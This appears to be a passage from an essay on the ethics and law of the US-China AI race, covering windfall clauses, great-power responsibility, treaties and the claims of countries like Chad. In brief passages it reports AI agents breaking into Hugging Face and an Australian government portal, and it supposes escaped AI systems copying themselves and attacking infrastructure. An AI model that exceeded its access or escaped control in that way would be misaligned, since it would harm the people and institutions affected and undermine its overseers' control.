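The racers could promise everyone a share of what they win instead of paying cash now. Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn argue for this in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020). They reason that developing superintelligence would impose a risk externality on everyone alive, so everyone should get some share of the benefits in compensation. They also think this should be easy to afford, because a small fraction of the gains could make everyone much richer.

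*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, turned the idea into a contract. An AI company would promise in advance to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. The sum would depend on the company's profits as a share of the world's total output, and one illustrative schedule works like income tax bands:

| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this band given away |
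|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | Nothing |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 1 to 10 percent | 20 percent |
| Above 10 percent | 50 percent |

World output is about $120 trillion a year. A company with profits of 2 percent of that, or $2.4 trillion, would be earning far more than any company ever has. Under the schedule, it would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion, and $240 billion on the remaining $1.2 trillion. The total of about $251 billion would give each of the world's 8.2 billion people $31 a year. If a life is valued at $1 million, a 0.1 percent risk of death is worth $1,000, which the herder would need 32 years to collect. For a 1 percent risk, he would need more than three centuries. The payments would therefore be generous as philanthropy, but they would be small compensation for the risk unless the company captured a much larger part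 of the world economy.

The promise attracts companies because they pay nothing unless they win. It could also make the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* found that a well-designed clause could give companies a reason to sign and to take more care, since a company that shares in its rival's winnings loses less by coming second. But the clause pays out only if the race succeeds, and competition could reduce the profits by lowering prices, which would benefit users but not people without electricity.

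No leading developer appears to have signed such a clause. OpenAI came closest. When it took outside investment in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to its non-profit parent for humanity's benefit. In October 2025 it removed the cap and gave investors ordinary shares. The non-profit received a stake of about 26 percent, then worth about $130 billion, and announced an initial $25 billion for health and for protection against AI's risks. This might produce more money, and sooner, than the cap, which no investor had yet reached. But OpenAI changed the terms without asking the intended beneficiaries, and it could do so because they had no contract.

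The distribution of Covid vaccines also gives reason for caution. Covax, the international programme to share the vaccines fairly, aimed to deliver two billion doses in 2021 but did not reach its first billion until January 2022, after rich countries had bought most of the early supply. Those countries served their own people first, although they had every reason to know that the promise mattered.

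A sharing promise would be worth more to the herder if it named him, or Chad, as a beneficiary with the right to enforce it, and if an independent trustee held shares from the start. At present, the attorneys general of Delaware and California are the officials best placed to hold OpenAI's non-profit to its purpose, and they answer to the voters of those two states.

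## Do great powers have a special right to take the risk?

In the factory example, the owner has no more rights than the villagers. States are also supposed to be equals, but the strongest have long claimed a special role in running the world. If that claim is justified for the United States and China, they might be entitled to take risks that an ordinary state may not, and countries outside the race would have weaker claims against them.

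The best argument for such a right starts from the fact that only great powers can manage the danger. A resolution backed by 150 countries can't slow a training run in Texas or Hangzhou, but an agreement between the American and Chinese governments could. If they manage the danger well, even countries that contributed nothing benefit. Chad contributed nothing to the arrangements that helped keep the United States and the Soviet Union from fighting a nuclear war, which would have harmed Chadians too. Finally, a state responsible for keeping order needs room to act. A president with an hour to decide how to contain an escaped AI system can't consult 192 other governments, and may have to accept one danger to avoid what he thinks is a greater one.

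Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser argued in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) that the largest member of an alliance tends to pay more than its share of the common defence, because it has the most to gain and the small members can rely on its spending. If small countries get their safety cheaply from great powers, it can seem unfair for them to dictate how the great powers provide it.

### What makes a power "great"

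Hedley Bull, a scholar of international relations, gave the classic account of how great powers help maintain international order in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). In his account, the world has no government, so order depends on practices that states share, including management by the great powers. Great powers manage their relations with each other by preserving a balance of power, avoiding or controlling crises, and limiting their wars. They also use their power over other states by acting alone in their own regions, respecting each other's spheres of influence, or acting together.

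On Bull's definition, a great power must have military strength, other states must recognise that it has certain special rights and duties, and its own leaders and people must accept those rights and duties. Napoleon's France and Nazi Germany had the strength, but Bull did not count them as great powers.

Inis Claude, an American scholar of the United Nations, also discussed what great powers owe, in *The Common Defense and Great-Power Responsibilities* (1986). Mlada Bukovansky and five colleagues developed the idea in *Special Responsibilities* (2012), which examines the American role in nuclear proliferation, climate change and global finance. States are equal in law but very unequal in power, and one way they deal with this is to give some states responsibilities that others don't have. Bukovansky and her colleagues argue that a state has this status only if others recognise it, and that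 a state that accepts a special responsibility becomes accountable for how it carries it out.

So the theory gives the racing states less than they need, because it makes their standing depend partly on countries like Chad. Bull himself doubted that the powers of his day had earned theirs. In 1980 he published an essay on the United States and the Soviet Union called *The Great Irresponsibles?*

Order among great powers also isn't always good for everyone else. In 1898 Britain and France came close to war when their troops confronted each other at Fashoda, on the Nile. They settled the matter the following March by drawing a line between their spheres of influence, with Darfur on the British side and Wadai, a sultanate in what is now eastern Chad, on the French. This was great-power management of the sort Bull described, and it worked, since Britain and France did not fight. But neither had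 consulted the sultan of Wadai, and French troops took his capital in 1909.

### From capability to duty

The argument for a special right is that great powers' capabilities give them a duty, that this duty gives them authority, and that this authority permits them to endanger others. Each of these steps needs its own defence.

Great powers have special duties because of what they are able to do. Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that someone who can save a drowning child with little sacrifice ought to do so, even if he did not push the child in. The United States and China have a stronger duty than Singer's passer-by, because their companies are creating the danger. Only they can negotiate limits with each other, warn other countries about their accidents and order their developers to isolate tests.

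A duty that comes from having a capability does not justify acquiring it. If a man keeps a tiger in a town and is the only person there who can handle it, he has a duty to keep the cage locked, but that duty does not justify keeping the tiger.

It is also unclear how capable the two powers are. Being the best at building AI is different from being able to control it. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. The two governments do clearly have power over the people who build AI.

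### From duty to authority

A duty sometimes brings authority. Firefighters may break down doors and lifeguards may order swimmers out of the water because they couldn't do their jobs otherwise. Usually a public body has given them these powers in advance.

David Estlund, who named the expert/boss fallacy, thinks that authority can sometimes arise without consent. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he imagines a flight attendant who takes charge after a plane crash and tells a passenger to help the injured. The passenger never agreed to obey her, but it would be wrong of him to refuse, and Estlund thinks this is enough to put him under her authority.

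The great powers could have authority of this kind in an emergency. Suppose an AI system had escaped and was copying itself through servers in Nairobi, and only American engineers knew how to stop it. Kenya's government would probably be wrong to refuse them access. Other countries might also have a duty to go along with the two powers if they agreed to stop anyone, including themselves, from building superintelligence. The two powers would have a much weaker case if they forbade others to build it while building it themselves.

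Emergency authority is narrow, though. The attendant may direct the rescue because the passengers need rescuing, but that need gives her no say over where they fly next. Similarly, authority to contain an escaped system would not include authority to decide for everyone that companies should keep building more powerful ones.

### From authority to a licence to endanger others

Public authorities endanger people, and they are often right to. Firefighters sometimes light a backfire, a controlled fire that burns off the fuel ahead of a bigger one. It might spread out of control and burn a house that would otherwise have survived.

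A defender of the race could argue that the United States is preventing a greater danger by building superintelligence under its own control before China does. This argument is stronger than it may look, because if it's true, a herder in Chad is safer with the American project than without it, even though the project also endangers him.

The argument that great powers have a special right to take the risk is a version of the claim that someone else would build advanced AI anyway, and China can make the same claim. If two states race because of each other, both should stop, just as two fire brigades should if each lit fires because of the other. A fire brigade also answers to a council and to courts for the houses it burns, whereas the racing states don't answer to anyone in countries outside the race, such as Chad.

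The argument for a licence therefore fails for the current race. It could succeed for a power that was reducing a danger it had not helped to create and that answered to the people it put at risk. But the licence would then come from meeting those conditions, not from being a great power.

### The Security Council

The UN Charter of 1945 contains the clearest case of a recognised special status for great powers. Under Article 24, the members give the Security Council "primary responsibility" for international peace and security and agree that it "acts on their behalf". Under Article 27, each of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto any decision that isn't procedural.

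The great powers defended the veto at the San Francisco conference with a form of the argument from burdens. They argued that since they would have to do most of the work of keeping the peace, others could not expect them to act on decisions they had opposed. Smaller states objected, and Australia proposed removing the veto from the Council's efforts to settle disputes peacefully. The proposal lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, tore up a copy of the draft Charter to show the other delegates what they would be doing if they rejected the veto.

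The smaller states' recognition of the veto was imperfect, though far better than none. They accepted it under pressure, but they knew what they were signing. Chad was still a French colony when the Charter was signed, and when it joined in 1960 it could only accept the Charter as it was.

The veto lets a permanent member stop the Security Council from acting against it, but it doesn't make the member's actions lawful. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine. The ban on aggression still applied to Russia, and the General Assembly condemned the invasion within a week by 141 votes to 5. Since that April, the Assembly has also had to hold a debate whenever a permanent member uses its veto. None of this stopped the war, so in practice protection from enforcement can be nearly as useful to a state as legal permission.

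In 2004 the fifteen governments on the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other private groups. The Council could probably also order every country to stop its companies from building superintelligence, but the United States or China could veto any version that applied to its own companies. Other members could block a one-sided ban with only seven of the fifteen votes, which would give them some protection, but they could not pass a fair one unless both the United States and China allowed it.

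### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, is closer to a bargain. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, under Article IV, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology and to help in developing it. Under Article VI, all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and nuclear disarmament, a promise that mainly concerns the five.

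Countries without nuclear weapons have benefited from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty isn't the only reason the number stayed low, but most countries are safer because their neighbours don't have the bomb. Peaceful nuclear technology has been useful too. In the 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency helped Zanzibar wipe out its tsetse flies, which spread a disease that kills cattle, by releasing males sterilised by radiation.

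The nuclear powers have been much slower to meet their commitments on disarmament. The Soviet arsenal kept growing until 1986, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states have a duty to conclude disarmament negotiations as well as start them, but the Marshall Islands later failed to get a ruling on whether any state had broken that duty.

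The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was due to run for only 25 years, which gave members without nuclear weapons a way to put pressure on the nuclear powers. In 1995 those members agreed to extend it indefinitely, and in return the nuclear powers promised, among other things, a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States and China signed the test ban treaty the next year, but neither has ratified it, and it has never come into force. Countries that strike a similar bargain over AI should keep an expiry date in it.

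If the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the five nuclear powers it recognises any permission to keep their weapons, that permission is temporary and conditional, because Article VI makes sense only if they are supposed to disarm eventually. Nuclear powers have been tempted to read the treaty more generously. In 2007 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, told parliament that it gave Britain the right to possess nuclear weapons. The treaty does acknowledge that Britain has them, but when the other members agreed to give up nuclear weapons of their own, they did not thereby agree that someone may threaten them.

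### Has anyone granted this for AI?

AI has no equivalent of either arrangement. No treaty names the United States and China as the states that may build frontier models, and no other country has agreed to stay out of the race in return for a share of the benefits or a promise of restraint. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries to develop AI, both without a vote. Other governments were evidently willing to let the two powers lead on those subjects, but neither resolution gave the two powers any special right.

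Recognition can be informal, as Bull knew, since the great powers of the nineteenth century had no treaty like the Charter. Other countries that urge the two powers to talk to each other are asking for more care, although one could argue that they are also accepting the two powers' leadership. ITWeb reported that in September 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments, especially those with the greatest AI capabilities, to take more responsibility for the risks. He was asserting that capability brings duty, which does not amount to recognising a right to go ahead.

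### What the two powers have agreed

The United States and China accept that they have some responsibility. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that, during the two countries' May 2026 summit in Beijing, their officials discussed a protocol to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said at the time that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance".

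The United States and China went further when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to open a channel to report AI incidents to each other. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who had rejected global control of AI at the Security Council that week, warned that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

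CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Donald Trump as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He thought the country was at least a year ahead and did not want to share what it had: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American account of the policy in a speech in New York. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. As AI advanced, he said, they would have to show how two nations can "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. This is close to the language of special responsibilities, but the dangers he described were shared risks and a misunderstanding "between our two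 systems", so the two powers seem to owe these responsibilities mainly to each other.

The summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November added little in writing. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. If both sides keep to this, it would reduce the danger of an accidental war, which threatens everyone. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements released after the talks included it. It is hard for anyone else to rely on a promise that only one side has reported. The same week, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

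Xi and Trump also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, in the first three-way summit of Chinese, Russian and American leaders. Xi told them that "major countries shoulder special responsibilities" (Xinhua, *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-US summit with Putin, Trump*, 2026). Trump said that their nuclear weapons gave the three countries a special responsibility, as Xinhua reported in *Trump stresses responsibility of U.S., China, Russia for world peace, stability* (2026).

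Gândul's *Summitul istoric SUA–Rusia–China s-a încheiat cu o declarație comună în patru puncte* (2026) gives the text of the three leaders' joint declaration, which covers UN reform, oil products, the International Criminal Court and nuclear war, but not AI. In the point on the court, which has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest, the leaders stress the fundamental importance of state consent. None of their countries belongs to the court, and they evidently think a state should not have to answer to a body it never accepted. Chad could make much the same argument about the risk from an AI race, which it never accepted either. Its case would be stronger, because its people face a greater danger than a president who has to avoid travelling to certain countries.

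### China's position

China emphasizes cooperation more than the United States does. In Washington in September, Xi said the two countries had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete, and that they should keep it under human control and prevent its misuse, according to Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). In Shenzhen, he repeated the point about human control. Trump used the same occasion to oppose "any form of globalist regulation".

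China's position is more attractive to countries outside the race, but it also serves China's interests. The country that is behind has the most to gain from sharing and from a slower pace. Trump drew the same conclusion when he said that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was leading. China's self-interest doesn't make its proposals wrong. A better test is whether China would accept limits on its own developers, and Xi made no specific offer in his remarks in Washington and Shenzhen.

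The Chinese scholar Wu Xinbo, of Fudan University, wrote in China Military's *Historic China-Russia-US summit helps lay the groundwork for global stability* (2026), after the Shenzhen summit, that coordination among major powers is not enough and that international mechanisms must also play a part. He was writing about world problems in general, but his point also applies to AI.

### A lead for the democracies

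Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued for a different special right, one for democracies. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he wrote that AI does not naturally favour democracy, and that autocrats could use it for surveillance, propaganda and conquest. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a clear lead by scaling up quickly, protecting its supply chain and denying its adversaries chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would then use AI to gain military superiority, and share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in exchange for their support. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology.

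The worry behind this argument is serious. A herder in Chad might be worse off in a world dominated by an autocracy with superintelligence than in one led by democracies, and a risk he never chose might be worth taking to prevent that. Amodei's company would profit from an American lead, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

The argument from democracy is weak because being democratic does not give a country authority over people who cannot vote there, such as Chadians now or the Marshallese in the 1950s. Democratic government might make the leading country less likely to abuse its power, and so lower the risk, but a prediction about its behavior does not give it the right to decide for others.

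The offer to share benefits is also worse for poor countries than the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article IV gives every member that keeps its non-proliferation commitments a right to peaceful nuclear technology, whatever its politics. Under Amodei's plan, the coalition would decide which countries had supported it enough to receive the benefits. A country that depended on the coalition's medicines could hardly object to the risks the coalition was taking.

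### What the most capable owe

In September, Guterres asked the leading countries to share information about new safety risks, cooperate on testing and work towards common safeguards. He also called for a responsible pace of AI development and an international framework, with independent oversight, for managing the risks.

The two powers have made some progress on the first of these, but only with each other. Other countries still benefit somewhat. The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, made people in other countries safer even though their governments could not use it. A similar channel for AI could stop Washington from mistaking a runaway Chinese AI agent for an attack.

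But most AI incidents so far have not been of this kind. When an OpenAI agent got into the Australian Medicare portal, Australia needed to know, and a line between Washington and Beijing would not have warned it. Guterres compared AI to the Cold War, when rivals built mechanisms to prevent catastrophe. Those rivals later went beyond their hotline. After Chernobyl, the nuclear powers accepted a duty to warn any country that their fallout might reach. The United States and China could do the same with little effort by agreeing to pass each serious alert from their new channel on to the countries it concerns.

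## Do benefiting from AI or wanting to race weaken a country's claims?

Being a great power doesn't entitle a state to endanger others, but the racing states can still question the standing of countries that object. Suppose three people in the village below the paint factory object to its solvent tanks. One buys the factory's paint, another sells it barrels, and the third is saving to build a factory of his own. The owner can reply that they are in no position to complain. Many countries outside the AI race resemble these villagers. Spaniards use American models heavily, the Netherlands sells the machines that print advanced chips, and the United Arab Emirates wants to lead in AI itself.

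### What users owe

Using a chatbot is poor evidence of consent to the race, but users might still owe something in return for the benefits of AI. H. L. A. Hart, a British legal philosopher, argued in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955) that people who restrict their own freedom for a joint enterprise have a right to the same restraint from everyone who benefits. If every other household on a street has stopped burning coal, the last one benefits from the cleaner air and should stop too. John Rawls added in *Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play* (1964) that the enterprise has to be just. A racing state could use this principle of fair play to argue that Spain benefits from AI and must therefore bear its share of the danger.

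Nozick thought the principle would let people force debts on others. Suppose your neighbours set up a public address system, and each gives up one day a year to play records and tell stories over it. You have enjoyed listening from your window. Nozick says you don't have to give up a day when your turn comes. He also says a group can't throw books into people's houses and then send them a bill.

Simmons answers that these examples involve people who merely receive a benefit, and that fair play binds only those who accept one. He imagines a man called Jones who refuses to help his neighbours dig a well, then sneaks out at night to take the water. Jones plainly owes his share. When a benefit is hard to avoid, like music in the street, Simmons thinks a person accepts it only if he takes it willingly, knows that other people's cooperation provides it and thinks it is worth the burden of contributing.

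The herder in Chad has received almost nothing from AI and accepted even less. A student in Madrid who pays for a chatbot has accepted its benefits, but it is hard to see what she still owes after paying the price the company set. Her purchase did not require her to risk dying in an engineered epidemic as well. On Hart's account, she would owe a debt because other people had held back for her sake, and the racing states are refusing to hold back.

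The principle of fair play applies much better to a pause than to the race. If the United States and China stopped developing frontier models, everyone would benefit from their restraint, and South Korea would be taking unfair advantage if it used the pause to overtake them.

### Gold from the sky

Seana Shiffrin's *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999) describes a case that is closer to the AI race. A rich man wants to give money to people on a neighbouring island, which he cannot visit or contact. He flies over it and drops cubes of gold, each worth $5 million, trying not to hit anyone. Most of the islanders are delighted, but one cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man keeps the gold and may well be better off overall. Shiffrin thinks the rich man still owes him an apology and compensation for the arm.

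Her explanation is that preventing harm can justify things that merely conferring a benefit cannot. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm to pull him from a burning car, but nobody may break a man's arm just to make him richer. The victim has a complaint even though many people would accept a broken arm for $5 million, because the choice was his. The rich man at least had the excuse that he couldn't ask, whereas the racing states can ask the countries they put at risk.

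By Shiffrin's reasoning, helping a student with her essays cannot justify endangering her. Medicines are different because they prevent harm, but on the illustrative figures the race endangers the herder more than it protects him, so it does not count as rescuing him. It might count as rescuing an elderly Spaniard with heart disease if new medicines had a 10 percent chance of saving her. Her complaint would then be weak, though her healthy grandson's would not be.

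Judges face a similar question when a wrongdoer has also benefited the victim. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1979), an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, would reduce damages only for a benefit to the same interest that the wrongdoer harmed. If an escaped AI agent damaged a Spanish hospital's computers, its developer could not subtract the value of the time its chatbot had saved in Spanish offices. The damages might be reduced somewhat if the break-in had exposed a weakness that the hospital then fixed.

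Countries that benefit from AI can also lose access to it. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Mythos from wide release because the model was so good at hacking, and it later released a scaled-back version, Fable 5, to the public. Andrea Miotti, who runs a group that campaigns against superintelligence, recounted in Persuasion that the US government then used export controls to bar foreigners from both models, and that Anthropic had to disable them. People abroad lost access to the company's newest models for some weeks in June.

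The government's worry was serious, and most users could manage without the models for a few weeks. But a Spanish company that had built its business on them could not have appealed. The US government can expose Spaniards to danger and also take away the benefits that were supposed to make up for it. Maheshwari and Nyholm count dependence that is hard to escape as part of domination, so on their theory heavy use of AI may even strengthen a country's complaint.

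### Signing for control and for supply

Countries that help build AI are in a more awkward position than those that only use it. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, a pact to protect the supply chains behind AI. The State Department named the nine as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models eight weeks earlier.

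More of the Call's signatories may have followed. Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026) reported that Germany, the Netherlands, Greece and the European Union joined Pax Silica, the American-led group behind the pact, in June. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) cited a report that Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission would sign the declaration a week after the others. All of these except Sweden had backed the Call.

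The declaration's signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that the industry needs. The State Department proposed five working groups: one on AI security and resilience, and others on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, and safe harbours and security hubs. Sean Tseng of The Epoch Times notes that the declaration refers to "hostile actors" without naming China, but China's foreign ministry still objected to "exclusive groupings".

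The September and November documents don't contradict each other, though a racing state could accuse Australia of asking for control in the first and helping the race in the second. The Call's signatories did not ask for a slowdown, and they wanted to deal with the risks "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", according to the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Stopping thieves also keeps dangerous models away from criminals. It may protect the American lead too, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model a leader that is further ahead can take more care. But Trump has ruled out using the lead to slow down, so Australia is helping a racer that has promised it nothing on safety in return.

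G. A. Cohen's *Casting the First Stone* (2006) discusses this kind of accusation. A critic can lose the right to condemn an act by doing it too or by being involved in it, but neither shows that the act is right. People may tell an arms dealer to keep quiet if he condemns a war fought with his guns, but that doesn't make the war any better, and the people being bombed can still complain.

Countries that help others race may also have to answer to countries like Chad. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state that knowingly helps another to break international law is responsible for that help. If careless racing breaches the duty of prevention, a government that licensed chip exports to a country it knew was racing carelessly might share the blame. This would be hard to prove, because most advanced chips are used for harmless work.

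### "You would do the same"

In early December 2026, the leaders of France, the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden, Finland and Croatia and the heads of eight large companies signed a pledge to get Europe back into the AI race, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*. ASML and the French developer Mistral AI, of which ASML owns about 11 percent, plan to build computing capacity in Europe for training models. "We are convinced that we can win this race, and we want to win," Emmanuel Macron said, as quoted in IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). Four of the six governments had backed the Call for Control, the Paris Declaration or both that autumn.

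An American official could accuse these leaders of hypocrisy by telling them that they would take the same risks in his place. R. Jay Wallace explains what is wrong with hypocritical blame in *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010). Anyone who blames others commits himself to judging his own conduct by the same standard. A hypocrite doesn't do this, so he treats himself as more deserving of protection from criticism than the people he criticises. He loses the standing to blame them, at least until he is willing to examine himself.

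A country can lose the standing to blame others without losing its claims against them. If someone robs a burglar's house, people can dismiss the burglar's complaints about theft, but the thief still has to return what he took. Similarly, if Macron called the Americans reckless, they could fairly ask what he would do in their place, but they would have no more right than before to endanger French people.

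Frick complicates this separation in *What We Owe to Hypocrites* (2016). Writing as a contractualist, he argues that the justification for an act can depend on who is giving it. If the same is true of complaints, a government that thinks any country able to race may do so cannot reasonably object when the United States acts on that principle. That seems right for a government that would race whatever others did. But this does not weaken the claims of the people it governs, most of whom have never endorsed that principle.

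Many governments want to race only because others are racing. Macron also said that Europeans had "no choice but to accelerate", and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, complained at the same summit that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology. Such governments may still prefer that nobody race, just as a villager who buys a gun because his neighbour has one may still prefer a village without guns. The test is whether they would stop racing if the others did.

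A government can show it would pass this test by offering to accept any limit it proposes for the racing states. The European signatories of the Call have partly done this, since the mandatory testing they asked for would apply to Mistral as much as to OpenAI, although the companies at the Paris summit wanted lighter European regulation. South Africa went much further on nuclear weapons, dismantling the six it had built and joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Four years later it had enough credibility to help negotiate the treaty's indefinite extension.

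A country that wants to race but isn't racing has also not yet put anyone in danger, like the villager who is still saving up for a factory. Dworkin's painting example shows that a buyer cannot hold an owner to a sale just because the owner would have agreed to it. Likewise, a racing state cannot justify endangering France by arguing that France would have done the same.

### What courts do with an imperfect claimant

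International courts have usually let claims go ahead even when the claimant had profited from the harm, added to it or done the same thing itself, though they have sometimes awarded less money.

Nauru is the best precedent for a claim by a country that benefited from the activity that harmed it. Australia ran the Pacific island on behalf of itself, Britain and New Zealand, and the three countries mined its phosphate for decades, leaving much of the land useless. Nauruans received royalties, and after independence in 1968 they ran the mines themselves and for a while were very rich. In 1989 Nauru sued Australia for the cost of restoring the land mined before the Nauruans took over. Australia argued, among other things, that Nauru had given up the claim. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in 1992 because Nauru had never clearly and unequivocally waived the claim, and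 Australia settled the next year for A$107 million.

The Marshall Islands waived its claims against the United States in the 1986 settlement. Signing the San Francisco Declaration is not a comparable waiver, because the pact concerns supply chains and does not address such claims.

A claimant that helped cause its own injury can recover less. Under the International Law Commission's articles, courts must take account of any wilful or negligent conduct by the injured state, or by the person it claims for, that contributed to the injury. Arbitrators in The Hague did this in 2014, after Russia had destroyed the oil company Yukos. They valued the shareholders' loss at about $66.7 billion, then deducted a quarter because the company had abused tax rules, leaving about $50 billion. A ministry that ignored warnings to fix its software might likewise recover less after an escaped AI agent attacked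 it. The country's sale of chip-making machines years earlier would be much harder to connect to the attack.

Russia had asked the arbitrators to dismiss the Yukos claim altogether under the "clean hands" doctrine, which holds that a court should not help a claimant whose own conduct in the matter was wrong. Lawyers dispute whether international law contains this doctrine, and the arbitrators refused to apply it. The International Court of Justice has never upheld it either, and in 2023 the court rejected it when the United States used it against Iran.

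The doctrine's best support comes from a 1937 case about the river Meuse. The Netherlands complained that a Belgian lock took water in breach of a treaty, although the Dutch had built a similar lock themselves. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice, rejected the complaint. Judge Manley Hudson explained that a state that keeps breaking a shared obligation should not take advantage of a similar breach by the other side. This reasoning would count against a country that sued the United States over badly isolated tests while its own developers ran tests of the same kind. It would not count against a country that merely hoped to have such developers one day.

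### Four countries and their people

If the world had a collective veto over extreme risks, some duty to consult and a scheme for redress, four countries would keep roughly the following claims.

| Country | Veto | Voice | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chad, which barely uses AI | A full share | Full | Full, for harm and for exposure |
| Spain, a heavy user | A full share | Full | Full for harm, perhaps less for exposure |
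| The Netherlands, an equipment supplier | A share, if it offers to restrict its own sales | Full, but it also owes others an answer | Full for harm to its people, perhaps less for exposure |
| The United Arab Emirates, an aspiring racer | A share, if it accepts the same limits | Full | Full for harm it did not help to cause, little for exposure |

Spain might receive a smaller payment than Chad for its exposure to race risks because Spaniards gain more from AI, which makes the system less unfair to them. Spain also has a weaker complaint about harms that come with the product, such as bad advice from a chatbot, because Spaniards chose to use it and could stop.

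Spanish users help fund the race through their subscriptions. Each pays very little, but a small contribution does not excuse them, just as it did not excuse the racing states. If their money gives them a responsibility, though, they owe it to people like the herder. Spain could meet some of it by supporting Chad's demand for a voice, or by paying into a fund for victims, as the beneficiary pays principle suggests. American companies do not gain permission to endanger Spaniards by selling to them.

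It would be strange for the Dutch government to demand a veto while licensing the sale of ASML's machines, since it could slow the race by refusing the licences and no other supplier could step in. IO+ reports that the government also opposes the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would further restrict ASML's sales and servicing in China. The company earns only about 1 percent of its revenue in Europe, so the Dutch have an understandable reason to protect its foreign markets. But a government that wants to keep equipping racers cannot fairly insist that others stop them. It could recover its share of the veto by offering to withhold machines from both sides as part of a wider agreement.

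The United Arab Emirates is open to all three objections. Its people use AI more than anyone else's. It has had an AI minister since 2017 and is building a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi with the United States, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). A government institute there trains its own models, called Falcon. The Emirates could use a veto to hold the leaders back while its own developers caught up, so it should have a veto only if it accepts the same limits. Other countries could partly check whether it was keeping to them. Miotti notes that the Federation of American Scientists has used free satellite images to map the construction of a large data centre in the Emirates. Such images show the buildings but not the models running inside them.

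Hosting the campus would also expose the Emirates to some claims from other countries. If an AI agent escaped from Abu Dhabi and damaged a port in Oman, Oman could ask the Emirati government whether it had taken enough care.

The Emirates is still entitled to a say even though it wants to race. The United States and China are the most eager racers, and they have agreed to warn each other about serious incidents. VOA reported in mid-November that the mechanism was not yet operating. But if the two countries can owe each other warnings while racing, they can also owe them to a country that only hopes to join the race.

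The conditions in the table apply to governments. Nearly nine in ten residents of the Emirates are foreigners, many of them builders, drivers and cleaners from South Asia, and they have no say in the government's AI plans. An Indian mason in Dubai is as exposed to extinction as the herder in Chad. Whatever the Emirati government has signed, he still has a claim not to face a large risk of death that nobody can justify to him, to be warned in time to protect himself, and to be compensated if an AI system injures him. He would have trouble enforcing any of these claims, because international law leaves it to a person's own government to bring most of them, and India signed the San Francisco Declaration too.

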